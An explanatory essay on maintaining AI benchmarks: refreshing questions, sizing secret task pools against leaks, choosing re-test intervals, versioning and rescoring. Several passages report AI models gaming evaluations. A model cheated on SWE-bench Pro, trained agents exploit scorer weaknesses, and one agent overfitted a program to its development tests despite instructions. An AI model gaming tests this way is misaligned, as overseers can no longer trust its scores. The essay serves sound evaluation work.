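Some benchmarks replace all their questions at regular intervals. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, present ArxivRoll, which builds a new test every six months from papers recently posted on the preprint server arXiv. A program turns passages into multiple-choice questions in which the model must put shuffled sentences in order, choose the sentences that fill gaps, or pick the passage that comes next. After using a test once, the researchers mark it as expired and publish it for others to check.

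A program writes the questions, so the researchers could test whether its random choices affect the score. They generated one test 32 times from the same papers and ran the model Llama 3 8B on every version. The standard deviation of its scores was below 1 point. This suggests that the random choices have little effect on the score, but it doesn't show that next year's papers will be as easy to follow as this year's.

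ArxivRoll also compares each model's score on the new test with its score on a public benchmark in the same field. For one such pair, the measure is

2 × (public score − new score) / (public score + new score)

A model that scores 80% on the public benchmark and 50% on the new test gets 0.46, while one that scores 60% and 50% gets 0.18. The researchers read a higher value as a sign that the public score is less reliable. But putting sentences in order is a different skill from solving mathematics problems, for example. The first model may be better than the second at mathematics and no better at following an argument, in which case its public score is accurate.

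Refreshing a benchmark of realistic tasks raises a different problem, because its makers usually want to improve it at the same time. Cognition, which sells the agent Devin, replaced version 1.1 of its coding benchmark with *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) and reported results for six models on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
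| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |

SWE-2 fell from third place to last, but the three models that had scored slightly below it lost 21 points on average. Only about 5 points of its drop are unusual and might reflect tuning to the older version. The new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code. The grading is stricter. A submission gets zero if it misses any essential requirement, and a larger task gives a weaker model more chances to miss one.

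The new version separates the models much better than the old one, but the two versions use different scales, so the difference between an old score and a new one doesn't measure progress. Running the same models on both versions is a first step towards linking the scales.

Choosing new tasks by difficulty makes such comparisons harder still. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected their final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current frontier models, but some tasks look difficult only because a model failed them by chance. Suppose a model passes each candidate task half the time, and the makers keep the tasks it fails on one attempt. Its score on the chosen tasks is 0% at selection, but about 50% when it is tested on them again. A successor with the same ability would also score about 50%, which would look like a large improvement.

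### Practising the format

Fresh questions that follow an old pattern give little protection against training on lookalike tasks, because a developer who has the template can generate as many practice questions as training requires.

Models can also practice the formats of coding benchmarks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a training set of 1,700 tasks that experts wrote for the data company Surge AI. Of these, 1,000 use the SWE-bench format and 700 imitate Terminal-Bench. Training on them will teach a model what these benchmarks usually require, even when every task is new.

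In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu gives an example from ordinary software of how much better a program can do on one test suite than on another. Luu had an agent spend a month building a program that searches text for patterns, with little supervision beyond instructions not to overfit.

On the test suite the agent used during development, the agent's program was 1.4 times as fast as the widely used Rust library for the same job. On searches the agent had not used, it was about ten times slower than the library, and some of those searches took too long to finish.

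Measuring both programs on both suites accounts for any difference in difficulty between the suites, with the Rust library serving as the unexposed system. The comparison is imperfect because Andrew Gallant, who made the first suite, also maintains the library and wrote the search tool that the second suite comes from, so he may have tuned the library for both. Such tuning could exaggerate the tenfold gap, but it would hardly explain searches that never finish. When Luu then told the agent that a hidden suite would be used to judge its work, the improvements carried over moderately better.

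### How large a pool of tasks must be

Evaluators can keep a large secret pool of tasks and draw a random selection for each round instead of replacing the test. They should run every system in a round on the same selection, or some systems will get easier tasks.

The pool size needed depends on what information leaks to developers. If they see only scores, a moderate pool helps a great deal. The majority-vote attack with 100 random lists gains about ten points on 500 fixed yes-or-no questions. If each score comes from a new random draw of 500 questions out of 5,000, and the attacker can't tell which questions were drawn, each score gives a tenth as much information about any one question, and the gain falls to about one point.

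A much larger pool is necessary if the tasks themselves leak, for example because a company keeps the questions that evaluators send to its model. With *n* tasks per round and a pool of *N*, the share of the next draw that has already leaked after *k* rounds is on average

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

The table gives this share for rounds of 100 tasks.

| Tasks in the pool | Leaked after 5 rounds | Leaked after 20 rounds |
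|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 18% |
| 40,000 | 1% | 5% |

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks that haven't leaked and passes every task that has. After 20 rounds, leaks would raise its score by about 7 points with a pool of 10,000 tasks and by 2 points with 40,000. Using each task only once would prevent this inflation, and 20 rounds would take only 2,000 tasks. It therefore makes sense to redraw from a pool when the tasks stay secret and to use each task once when they don't.

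Even 2,000 is a lot of tasks for people to write by hand. DeepSWE has 113 and ExpertCrowd-SWE has 100. A generator can produce any number, but questions from one template are not independent evidence. The formula for the value of a panel of judges applies here too. If *m* questions come from each template, and success on two questions from the same template has a correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent questions they are worth is

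total questions / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 questions from 100 templates. With a correlation of 0.5 between results on questions from the same template, they are equivalent to about 196 independent questions. Generating a million more from the same templates would raise that only to 200, while spreading the original 5,000 over 200 templates would raise it to about 385.

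## When should a harness be re-tested, repaired or retired?

Controls, planted faults, audits and altered tasks show how a harness works on the day of the test. Afterwards libraries change, tasks leak and stronger models arrive, so the results go out of date. A team can repeat the tests on a fixed schedule, or whenever something could have changed what a score means.

### Events and the calendar

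| Event | Possible problem | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A new generation of models | The new models can exploit a weakness that older ones could not | Have a new model attack the harness, and review its passing runs |
| A changed library, machine, scaffold or judge | Old and new scores measure different things | Run the frozen reference system and rescore saved work |
| An unexplained jump, up or down | A leak, an exploit or a broken environment | Read the runs on tasks whose verdict changed |
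| Near-perfect scores | Scoring errors outnumber real failures | Audit the remaining failures and a sample of passes |

A very high score can itself be suspicious. If an audit has found that 10% of tasks are almost impossible to pass using only their instructions, a score of 97% suggests memorised answers, cheating or an error in the audit.

Re-testing after an event, such as a change to the harness, catches a fault soon after it appears. FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, shows how often such changes can occur. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five changes between 13 November 2025 and 23 January 2026. One let models use ten times as much text, because they were increasingly reaching the limit. Two upgraded Inspect, the software that runs the evaluation. All five came within about ten weeks, so a harness tested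 quarterly might not have been re-tested until after the last one.

Scheduled re-tests are meant to catch changes that nobody notices, such as a provider altering a hosted model without announcing it. They also protect against wishful thinking. A team may be happy to accept a five-point jump in its own product's score, but a scheduled test happens whether or not anyone is suspicious.

Official guidance doesn't specify how often to re-test a harness. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments, built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation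 of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends periodic human review alongside automated scoring, but it doesn't specify how often, or which practices a team with little money should put first.

### An interval from safety engineering

Engineers who maintain safety equipment have a method for choosing how often to test it. A shutdown valve in a chemical plant may stay open for years, and if it jams, nobody notices until an emergency or a test. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, calls a periodic test for such hidden faults a proof test.

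Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of *r* per year, and a complete test every *T* years finds and repairs them. A fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval. The equipment is therefore broken for about this share of the time:

*r* × *T* / 2

With one fault every five years, *r* is 0.2. The equipment is then broken 10% of the time if it is tested yearly, and 2.5% if it is tested quarterly. For equipment that rarely has to act, the lowest safety grade in IEC 61508 requires that share to average below 10%.

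Real tests miss some faults. If each test finds a share *c* of them, and the rest persist until the equipment is replaced after *L* years, the broken share becomes

*c* × *r* × *T* / 2 + (1 − *c*) × *r* × *L* / 2

The table applies this to a harness with a three-year life and the same fault rate.

| Interval | Test finds every fault | Test finds 95% | Test finds 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 10% | 11% | 14% |
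| Quarterly | 2.5% | 3.9% | 8% |
| Monthly | 0.8% | 2.3% | 6.7% |

If a team tests its harness every quarter with a test that finds 80% of faults, switching to monthly tests reduces the time the harness is broken only from 8% to 6.7%. This is because 6 of the original 8 percentage points come from faults that the test misses however often it is repeated. Improving the quarterly test so that it finds 95% of faults reduces the figure to 3.9%. Keeping the original test and adding one complete test a year, by a different method, would reduce it to 4%.

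Testing after known changes can also replace some scheduled tests. If 70% of faults come from changes the team knows about, and the team runs a full test after each one, only the other 30% go undetected until the next scheduled test. Testing yearly then leaves the harness broken 3% of the time, almost as good as quarterly tests alone.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The fault rate of 0.2 is only an illustration. A team can estimate its own rate from the faults it has found, but a small count gives a very rough estimate. Two faults in two years suggest a rate of one a year, with a 95% interval from one every eight years to almost four a year. The count also omits any faults that the team's tests can't find.

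The formula assumes that faults arise at a steady rate, rarely overlap and get repaired as soon as a test finds them. It also assumes that people use the harness evenly over time. But teams do much of their testing when a new model comes out, which is also when new faults tend to appear, so the share of bad results can be larger than the share of months in which the harness is faulty.

Faults in a harness are more serious when the agent adapts to it. If training rewards whatever passes, the agent tends to exploit a weakness in the scorer more often over time, whereas a jammed safety valve doesn't make emergencies more likely. Training can reinforce the use of any fault that the regular test misses, so most of the passes from a slightly broken harness can be false.

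Such a weakness may also have existed from the start. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated far more often than GPT-5.1. The risk rose when a model arrived that could and would use the openings, and a fault rate estimated from GPT-5.1's runs would not have predicted this. The calculation is therefore useful for drift in libraries, websites and machines, but for adaptive agents, a team needs to test whenever the agents change and include some planted faults and attacks that it hasn't used before.

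### Intervals that respond to results

Laboratories similarly have to decide when to recalibrate scales and thermometers. ILAC-G24/OIML D 10, a joint guideline from two international measurement organisations, describes several ways to adjust the time between calibrations. In the "staircase" method, a laboratory lengthens the interval if an instrument's error is well within the permitted limit, for example no more than 80% of it, and shortens the interval if the error exceeds the limit. Another method measures the interval in hours of use instead of months.

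Both methods can be adapted to a harness. A team could start by testing quarterly, move to every four months after two clean results, and halve the interval after a fault. For leaks, it makes sense to count how often the test set is used, because what developers learn about it depends on how many scores they have seen. A test set that has returned 1,000 scores in a month may need replacing before one that has returned 20 in a year.

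The staircase works less well for software, because a run of clean tests is weaker grounds for lengthening the interval. A scale often drifts gradually, so a small error can show up before a large one, but a parser can work perfectly until an update breaks it completely. When a calibration fails, laboratories check whether the fault affected any measurements made since the last good calibration. A team that finds a broken scorer should likewise re-examine every score produced since the scorer last passed a test.

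Exam boards have to watch individual questions. Many of them use a statistical model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between the candidate's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*))

When a test-taker's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Suppose a later group has the same ability, judged by the other questions, but 75% get this question right. Its apparent difficulty has fallen by ln 3, or about 1.1 units. The question may have leaked, or schools may have started teaching the topic. Exam boards call this change *item parameter drift*. Computerised exams limit how often each question appears, which slows leaks.

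The same check can identify a benchmark task that systems have begun to pass more often than their other results predict. But exam boards have thousands of candidates, while a benchmark may have results from a few dozen models trained on much of the same data. If all the tasks leak together, every model looks more able and no single task stands out, so a few secret tasks are needed to detect the leak.

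AI evaluators are starting to use related statistical models. In NIST AI 800-3, CAISI applied them to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and found that the statistical models often measured the uncertainty in scores more precisely than current techniques.

### Version numbers

After a team repairs a fault found in a re-test, readers need to know which version of the harness produced each score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests semantic versioning, a three-part numbering system from software. In version 2.1.3, the first number changes with a significant redesign, the second with an addition or adjustment, and the third with a bug fix.

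A bug fix can still change scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models by their average score over many benchmarks, released version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index. It replaced three model judges with one newer judge, chosen for its agreement with people, and updated a customer-service benchmark. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2's rose by 2.7. Since the Index is an average, Muse Spark must have gained more than 2.7 points on at least one benchmark. The company changed the judge and the benchmark together, so we can't tell from the totals which change caused the gain.

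Artificial Analysis republished all its scores on the new version, which kept them comparable. If a team can't do that, it should change the first number in the harness's version even for a small repair, because readers mainly need to know whether they can compare two scores.

Without version numbers, readers can easily get a comparison of scores backwards. Claude Opus 5 led the Index with 63 in August, and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, led with 58 in October. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis moved the Index to version 5, which has harder benchmarks. VentureBeat reported that an earlier change had lowered the top score from 73 to 50 or below.

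### Rescoring old results

The repair determines how much old work a team has to repeat. Epoch AI's changes to FrontierMath include three different cases.

| Fault | What Epoch AI did with earlier results |
|---|---|
| The scorer mishandled one Tier 4 problem | Regraded the saved answers, and credited five model configurations |
| Another Tier 4 problem was wrongly stated | Ran that problem again for every model that had scored above 10% |
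| The text limit was too low for recent models | Ran a selection of recent, high-performing models again |

Regrading takes almost no effort if the answers were saved. If the problem itself was misstated, the models need to be run again on the corrected version, because their old answers respond to a different question. Several models correctly solved one of FrontierMath's public problems as printed, but its makers had intended a different problem.

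Partial reruns save money but leave some scores that can't be fairly compared. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, had 48 private problems, so each was worth 2.1 percentage points. A model at or below the 10% cut-off for reruns could still be missing those points. The change to the text limit matters more, because rerun models had a limit ten times higher than the others. A difference in scores between the two groups could therefore reflect the limit as well as ability.

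The next repair was far larger. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then reviewed the dataset. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records the result, released on 12 June:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Unchanged | Total in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
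| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 172 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 31 | 43 |

The errors affected 42% of the collection, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted it. Drift did not cause them, so more frequent routine tests would not have prevented them. The available reviewers had improved, so a new generation of models is a reason to repeat an old audit as well as to look for new attacks.

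Version 1 could have greatly understated a solver's ability. If all 19 faults in Tier 4 made the scorer reject correct answers, a perfect solver would have scored 62% on version 1 and 100% on version 2. The true effect is probably smaller, since a faulty problem may still have a usable answer. But a higher score on version 2 than on version 1 is not by itself evidence of progress.

The 31 unchanged problems give a fairer comparison if the text limits match. They are few, so a score of 50% on them has a standard error of about 9 points, compared with 4 points for the 172 unchanged problems in Tiers 1–3. The comparison also requires the result for each problem, with the model version and settings. A team that saved only the totals would have to rerun the old models, if they are still available.

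### Linking an old scale to a new one

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects, made by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Scale Labs says an earlier revision of HLE used models with web search to find questions to remove, and replaced some of them from a backup pool. The newer HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in October 2026.

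| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | HLE-Diamond score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

The whole 4-point gap comes from the knowledge questions. If they made up only a fifth of the test, the gap would be 1.6 points. A revision that changes the mix of questions can therefore change a lead even if it corrects no answers. To compare a new score with an old HLE score, a team should use only questions that appear unchanged in both versions, and compare reasoning and knowledge separately.

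Removing easy tasks also lowers some systems' scores more than others. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, and Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the other 40. If it can also solve all 30 dropped questions, it would score 84% on the full set. A weaker model that solved 27 of the dropped questions and 18 of the other 40 would score 64% on the full set but 45% on the shorter one. Dropping the easy questions would then widen GPT-6 Astra's lead from 20 points to 27.

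When two versions share no tasks, a team can link them by running the same systems on both and, for example, fitting a straight line that converts old scores into new ones. Cognition ran six models on both versions of FrontierCode. A line fitted to five of them predicts a score of 33.5% on the new version for the sixth, SWE-2, but it scored 23.9%. The 10-point error may come partly from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship and partly from tuning to the old version. Whatever the cause, the line is too inaccurate to replace running a model on the new version.

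Using many benchmarks makes the link less dependent on any one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's score rises roughly linearly with its ability between 0% and 100%, and it estimates each benchmark's difficulty using the scores of models tested on several benchmarks. Epoch AI applies the method in its Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale is otherwise arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more ability than 130.

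A single scale suits long-term trends, but it treats ability as one quantity. If a model improves at coding and gets worse at medicine, its overall position may hardly move. Exposed tasks also inflate the link, because a model that has memorised them looks more able on every benchmark. Errors build up over repeated revisions. If each link has an independent standard error of 2 points, a comparison across four links has a standard error of 4 points.

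### A schedule for a small team

Suppose a team has 100 agent tasks and pays its staff $80 an hour. Artificial Analysis reports an average cost of $1.27 per task for GPT-6.1 Sol on its Index, a reasonable figure for planning. The other prices come from published studies: up to $10 to review a run in full, 29 cents for five models to audit a task, and $2.50 to strengthen that task's tests.

| When | Work | Agent and model costs | Staff time |
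|---|---|---|---|
| After any change to the harness | Known-answer controls on every task | Almost nothing | Under an hour |
| Every quarter | Controls; planted faults, a fifth of them new; the frozen reference system three times; the judge on 200 labelled answers | $381 | 1 day |
| Each new model generation, about three times a year | The new model attacks every task once; full review of 30 passing runs | $427 | 1 day |
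| Every year | An audit by someone who did not build the harness; stronger tests; 100 new expert labels | $279 | 7 days |

This adds up to 14 working days and about $12,000 a year, roughly three-quarters of it for staff time. Using Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, which costs $10.04 per task, would raise the total to about $25,000. The estimate assumes that each label takes ten minutes, and a team that needs doctors or lawyers to do the labeling will pay much more.

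If the harness develops one fault every five years, quarterly tests find 80% of faults, and the yearly audit finds all the rest, the harness would be broken about 4% of the time. If the audit found only half of the rest, that would rise to about 6%. Neither figure accounts for agents that adapt, so the table has a separate row for new models.

Any of these results should also trigger a full re-test before the next scheduled date:

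1. The reference solution fails, or an empty submission passes.
2. The frozen reference system moves by more than twice the standard error of the difference.
3. A system gains or loses more than 10 points with no similar change on related benchmarks.
4. The best score comes within 5 points of the share of tasks that the team believes are sound.

If the team has only a few days, it should keep the controls and the attack by each new model, because both can expose faults that affect most tasks at once. The reference runs are the easiest part to reduce, since two runs still detect a large shift.

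### When to retire a harness

The share of broken tasks is a poor criterion for retirement. Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath despite errors in 42% of its problems, which made sense because new problems of that difficulty take experts a long time to write. A team that can generate equivalent tasks in an afternoon might discard a set with far fewer errors. The following conditions are better reasons to stop using a harness for ranking systems:

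- The leading systems differ by less than the harness's own scoring error, and no harder tasks of the same kind are available.
- The tasks have leaked, and exposed systems lose clearly more than unexposed ones on fresh replacements.
- New attacks still succeed on many tasks after three rounds of repair.
- Repairs would cost more than a replacement, counting the time for which the repaired version would stay useful.

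Leaked tasks were one of OpenAI's reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified.

Maintainers can easily overestimate how long a repair will be useful. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis updated the scoring of four benchmarks in its Index. By the end of October, only AA-Omniscience remained, in a revised form. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the other three among 14 legacy evaluations. Switching a judge takes little enough work to be justified for twelve weeks of use, but hundreds of hours of engineering would not have been.

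A harness no longer used to rank systems can still detect regressions, and some decisions don't require a ranking. For example, a company that requires every release to pass a test of basic safety behaviour hopes for near-perfect scores, so it should judge the test by how reliably it catches planted failures. The company should retire the test once the test no longer catches them or the systems have learned to recognise it.

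Before switching off the old version, the team should run about five systems with a wide range of scores on both versions. For the 100-task example, that costs about $1,300 at $1.27 per attempt. Waiting can make the comparison impossible, because companies withdraw hosted models and old environments stop building.
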